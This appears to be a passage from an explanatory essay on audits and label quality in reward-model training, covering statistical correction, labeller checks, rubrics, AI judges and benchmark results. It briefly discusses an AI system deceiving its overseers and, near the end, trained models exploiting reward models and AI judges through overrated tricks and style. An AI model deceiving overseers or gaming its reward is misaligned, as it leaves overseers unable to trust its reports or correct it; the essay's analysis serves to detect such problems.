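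If the quick and slow labels differed on 30% of items, the correction would make the estimate less precise than one based on the slow labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the quick labels less weight when they predict the slow labels poorly.

The correction applies only to an average. If the audit is representative, about 11,000 of the 62,000 approvals and 3,000 of the rejections are wrong, but nobody knows which ones. Changing 8,000 approvals to rejections at random would produce the right overall rate of 54%, but it would fix about 1,400 wrong labels and spoil about 6,600 correct ones, raising the number of errors from 14,000 to about 19,200.

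A corrected rate is therefore more useful for comparing two models, or deciding whether a model is ready for release, than for training. It can also show where to spend more money. If quick labels overstate the rate by 30 points on medical questions and by 3 points on everything else, the team should buy careful labels for medical questions. In principle, a team can apply the same correction to the average error that a reward model minimises in training. But a small audit makes that correction noisy, and a large reward model could memorise the audited items.

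The team has to choose items to audit at random or adjust for how it chose them. If it audits 10% of disputed items and 1% of the rest, it should count each audited disputed item as 10 items and each of the others as 100. Otherwise, the disputed items will make the quick labels look worse than they are.

Random audits also often miss rare problems. If 1 in 5,000 outputs has a serious fault, an audit of 1,000 has an 18% chance of including at least one. A clean audit of that size shows only that the fault probably affects fewer than about 0.3% of outputs.

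If an audit finds that a system has been deceiving its overseers, Karnofsky thinks the company should conclude that its methods aren't working, look for fundamental improvements and warn others. He argues against just penalising the behaviour and continuing. Correcting an approval rate is a different response, so a team could decide in advance which findings count as ordinary mistakes and which stop the training run.

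### Checking the labellers

Audits can also check the labellers, a common use of expert review. This check works less well for preferences than for facts, because a careful labeller may legitimately disagree with the expert. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a labeller who considers some items carefully and picks at random on the rest. They then calculate how many items a company must inspect to tell good work from bad.

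Suppose the population splits 70–30 on every item, and the expert and a careful labeller each answer like a randomly chosen member of it. They agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a labeller who picks at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. A company would need to inspect about 300 items to have an 80% chance of telling the two labellers apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore propose repeating some questions to check whether labellers give the same answers. If careful labellers repeat their own answers 90% of the time, about ten repeated questions are enough to distinguish one from someone who picks at random. This check measures consistency, so it doesn't replace an audit for accuracy.

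The same inspections can determine labellers' pay. In the researchers' model, a company loses some value because it can't observe effort directly, and inspecting more items reduces that loss. If pay rises steadily with the inspection score, quadrupling the inspections cuts the loss to about a quarter. With an all-or-nothing bonus, going from 100 to 400 inspections cuts it to about 44%. This favours pay that rises steadily over a bonus with a cut-off, although the model assumes labellers respond rationally to pay, and real labellers may not.

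### Rubrics, principles and AI labellers

Instead of labelling more items carefully, a team can put the careful work into instructions for an AI labeller. A rubric lists criteria with points. A pharmacist might write this one for the question about apixaban and knee pain:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen and apixaban together raise the risk of bleeding | +5 | 0 | 0 |
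| Suggests a safer painkiller | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Is friendly | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | −9 | 3 |

An AI labeller with no medical training data beyond the rubric could use it to label thousands of answers to this question. But an error in the rubric would affect all of those labels, not just one. If the pharmacist had forgotten the first three criteria, every label would reward friendliness.

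Written principles are more general. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, an AI system compares outputs using principles such as choosing the less harmful response. One set of principles can cover a whole training run, but the AI labeller has to work out what each principle implies for a particular request. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used something in between. AI models wrote a separate guideline for each comparison, along with a list of the qualities the user probably wanted. People who checked 500 of these rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, and the lists 4.52.

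The researchers also tested how often different kinds of labeller matched their carefully verified human labels:

| Labeller | Agreement on objective items | Agreement on subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Human guidance made the AI labels match the verified labels much better, and on objective items they matched more often than the labels of people working without AI tools. But the people who made the verified labels were allowed to consult AI models, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared source, as with the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions. The examples in the last row came from the same verified collection as the test items.

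### More computation for the judge

AI labellers can now spend more computation on each judgement by reasoning before they give a score. This resembles giving a person more time, so one might expect it to bring the labels closer to slow human ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes results for one older OpenAI model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. The test, JudgeBench, asks which of two answers is objectively correct:

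| Reasoning effort | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 74.8% |
| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 81.9% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% |

Extra effort helped greatly with reasoning and coding, where a judge can work out the answer. It helped much less with knowledge, just as extra time doesn't help a labeller who can't look anything up. Reward models with 8 billion parameters, which produce a score without reasoning, scored higher on knowledge questions (up to 79.9%) than o3-mini at its highest effort.

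Repeating the judgement can help less than reasoning for longer. J1-Llama-70B, a judge trained to reason, matched 66.3% of human preferences with one verdict and 67.0% with the majority of 32. On questions with known answers, its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.7%. The gains were probably small because many of the verdicts contained the same mistakes.

None of these tests uses slow human labels. JudgeBench has objective answers, and the human preferences in the J1 comparison are votes from visitors to a chatbot website. The evidence supports giving the judge more computation on problems it can solve by working through them. It is unknown whether more computation also brings the judge closer to a supervisor's reflective judgement on tone, risk or values. A team could test this by increasing the judge's computation in steps and comparing each set of labels with one-hour human labels. If the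 extra computation helps, agreement should be highest at the last step. The retest agreement of the slow labels would show roughly how much improvement is possible.

### Quality against quantity

The strongest recent evidence for collecting fewer, better labels also comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues. In one experiment, they added 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets to their training data, and the reward model did no better than the one they started with. In another, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 290,000 comparisons that had passed their selection process. It scored higher on average than the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

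They also compared three ways for the same people to label. Each used a different but similar set of comparisons:

| Training data | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
| Plus labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus labels from people who also saw the AI-written guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Plus labels from people who followed the full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

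Before this experiment, the researchers had trained a model on each of the three sets and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The choice of items could therefore explain the gain of 0.4, but not the gap between 0.4 and 3.2. That gap suggests that a careful protocol can matter more than having a person provide the label. Since the protocols differed in information, aids and instructions, the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

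Each of these labels took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, which is not slow by the standards of earlier sections, and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The labellers also prioritised clear, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers suspect this helped partly because benchmarks also contain mostly clear cases. The results are therefore good evidence for checking facts and removing wrong labels, but provide little evidence about hard questions of value. The figures also come from the developer itself.

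For a budget of $50,000, the paper suggests 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each, and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each. The first two items already use the whole budget, leaving nothing for the automatic checks. One split that fits the budget is 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 300,000 guided AI labels ($15,000) and a million automatic checks ($10,000).

### Whether careful labels produce better models

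A higher score for a reward model is useful only if the system trained with it also improves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with their old and new reward models and tested it on four benchmarks of conversation and instruction following:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers only | 33.2 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the old 8-billion-parameter reward model | 31.6 |
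| Plus reinforcement learning with the old 27-billion-parameter reward model | 34.4 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model | 40.9 |

The old reward model of the same size made the system slightly worse, while the new one made it much better. However, the new reward model's training data was both far larger and more carefully chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality. The benchmarks also measure helpfulness rather than honesty or safety.

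No published experiment seems to vary only the time spent on each label and then measure how the trained system behaves. The hindsight experiment with the shopping chatbot comes closest, since it changed when the labels were given and then tested the chatbots on people. But it changed the information available to the labeller, not the time spent on each label, and the labeller was a language model.

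A direct test would compare 100,000 one-minute labels with 1,667 one-hour labels, since both sets take the same 1,667 hours to produce. The team would train a reward model on each set, use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, and have a separate group judge the results slowly. A third version could mix the two kinds of label. The quick labels might still work better, because 1,667 examples may be too few for a reward model to learn from, however good they are.

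### How training finds the errors

A reward model can agree with careful labels on nearly every ordinary output and still be a poor guide for training, because training favours any output that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs contains a trick that careful labellers would reject, and that all other outputs get the same score. With the earlier formula and β = 0.5, the share of outputs with the trick after training depends on how far the reward model overrates it:

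| Extra score for the trick | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 points | 0.1% | 29% |
| 5 points | 0.1% | 96% |

An audit of 1,000 outputs before training would find one such output on average and lower the corrected approval rate by a tenth of a point. After training, the trick could appear in almost every output. The 8-point correction in the earlier example would have the same problem, because it describes the outputs the team audited, not those the model later learns to produce.

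Favouring attractive presentation is one error of this kind. On the RM-Bench benchmark, Skywork's old 27-billion-parameter reward model chose the correct answer 71.9% of the time when both answers had a similar style, but only 42.1% of the time when the wrong answer had the better style. A system trained with it could therefore often get more reward for style than for accuracy. Better data made the gap much smaller, with the new 8-billion-parameter model scoring 95.0% and 86.5%.

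Judges that reason before scoring seem harder to exploit, but they can still be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training with small AI judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. All the trained systems eventually received very high scores from their own judge. A much larger AI model also scored these systems, and its scores for those trained with non-reasoning judges fell to a very low level. Its scores for those trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and declined less, but they still fell as training continued. People might have scored the outputs differently from the larger model.

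A team therefore needs new careful labels throughout training, on outputs from the current version of the model. It could split each audit between a random sample, which measures the overall error, and the outputs whose rewards have risen fastest, which are more likely to contain a new trick. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a similar repeated search, but it searched existing datasets, and a model in training can make mistakes that no existing dataset contains.

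Training the reward model on the new labels helps it stop rewarding the tricks they reveal. But once it has learned from an audited item, its score on that item is no longer an independent test. Karnofsky makes a similar point about examining an AI's internal state, which may be a more trustworthy test if developers have never used it to set rewards. The team should keep part of every audit out of training, even though audit labels are the most expensive ones it has.
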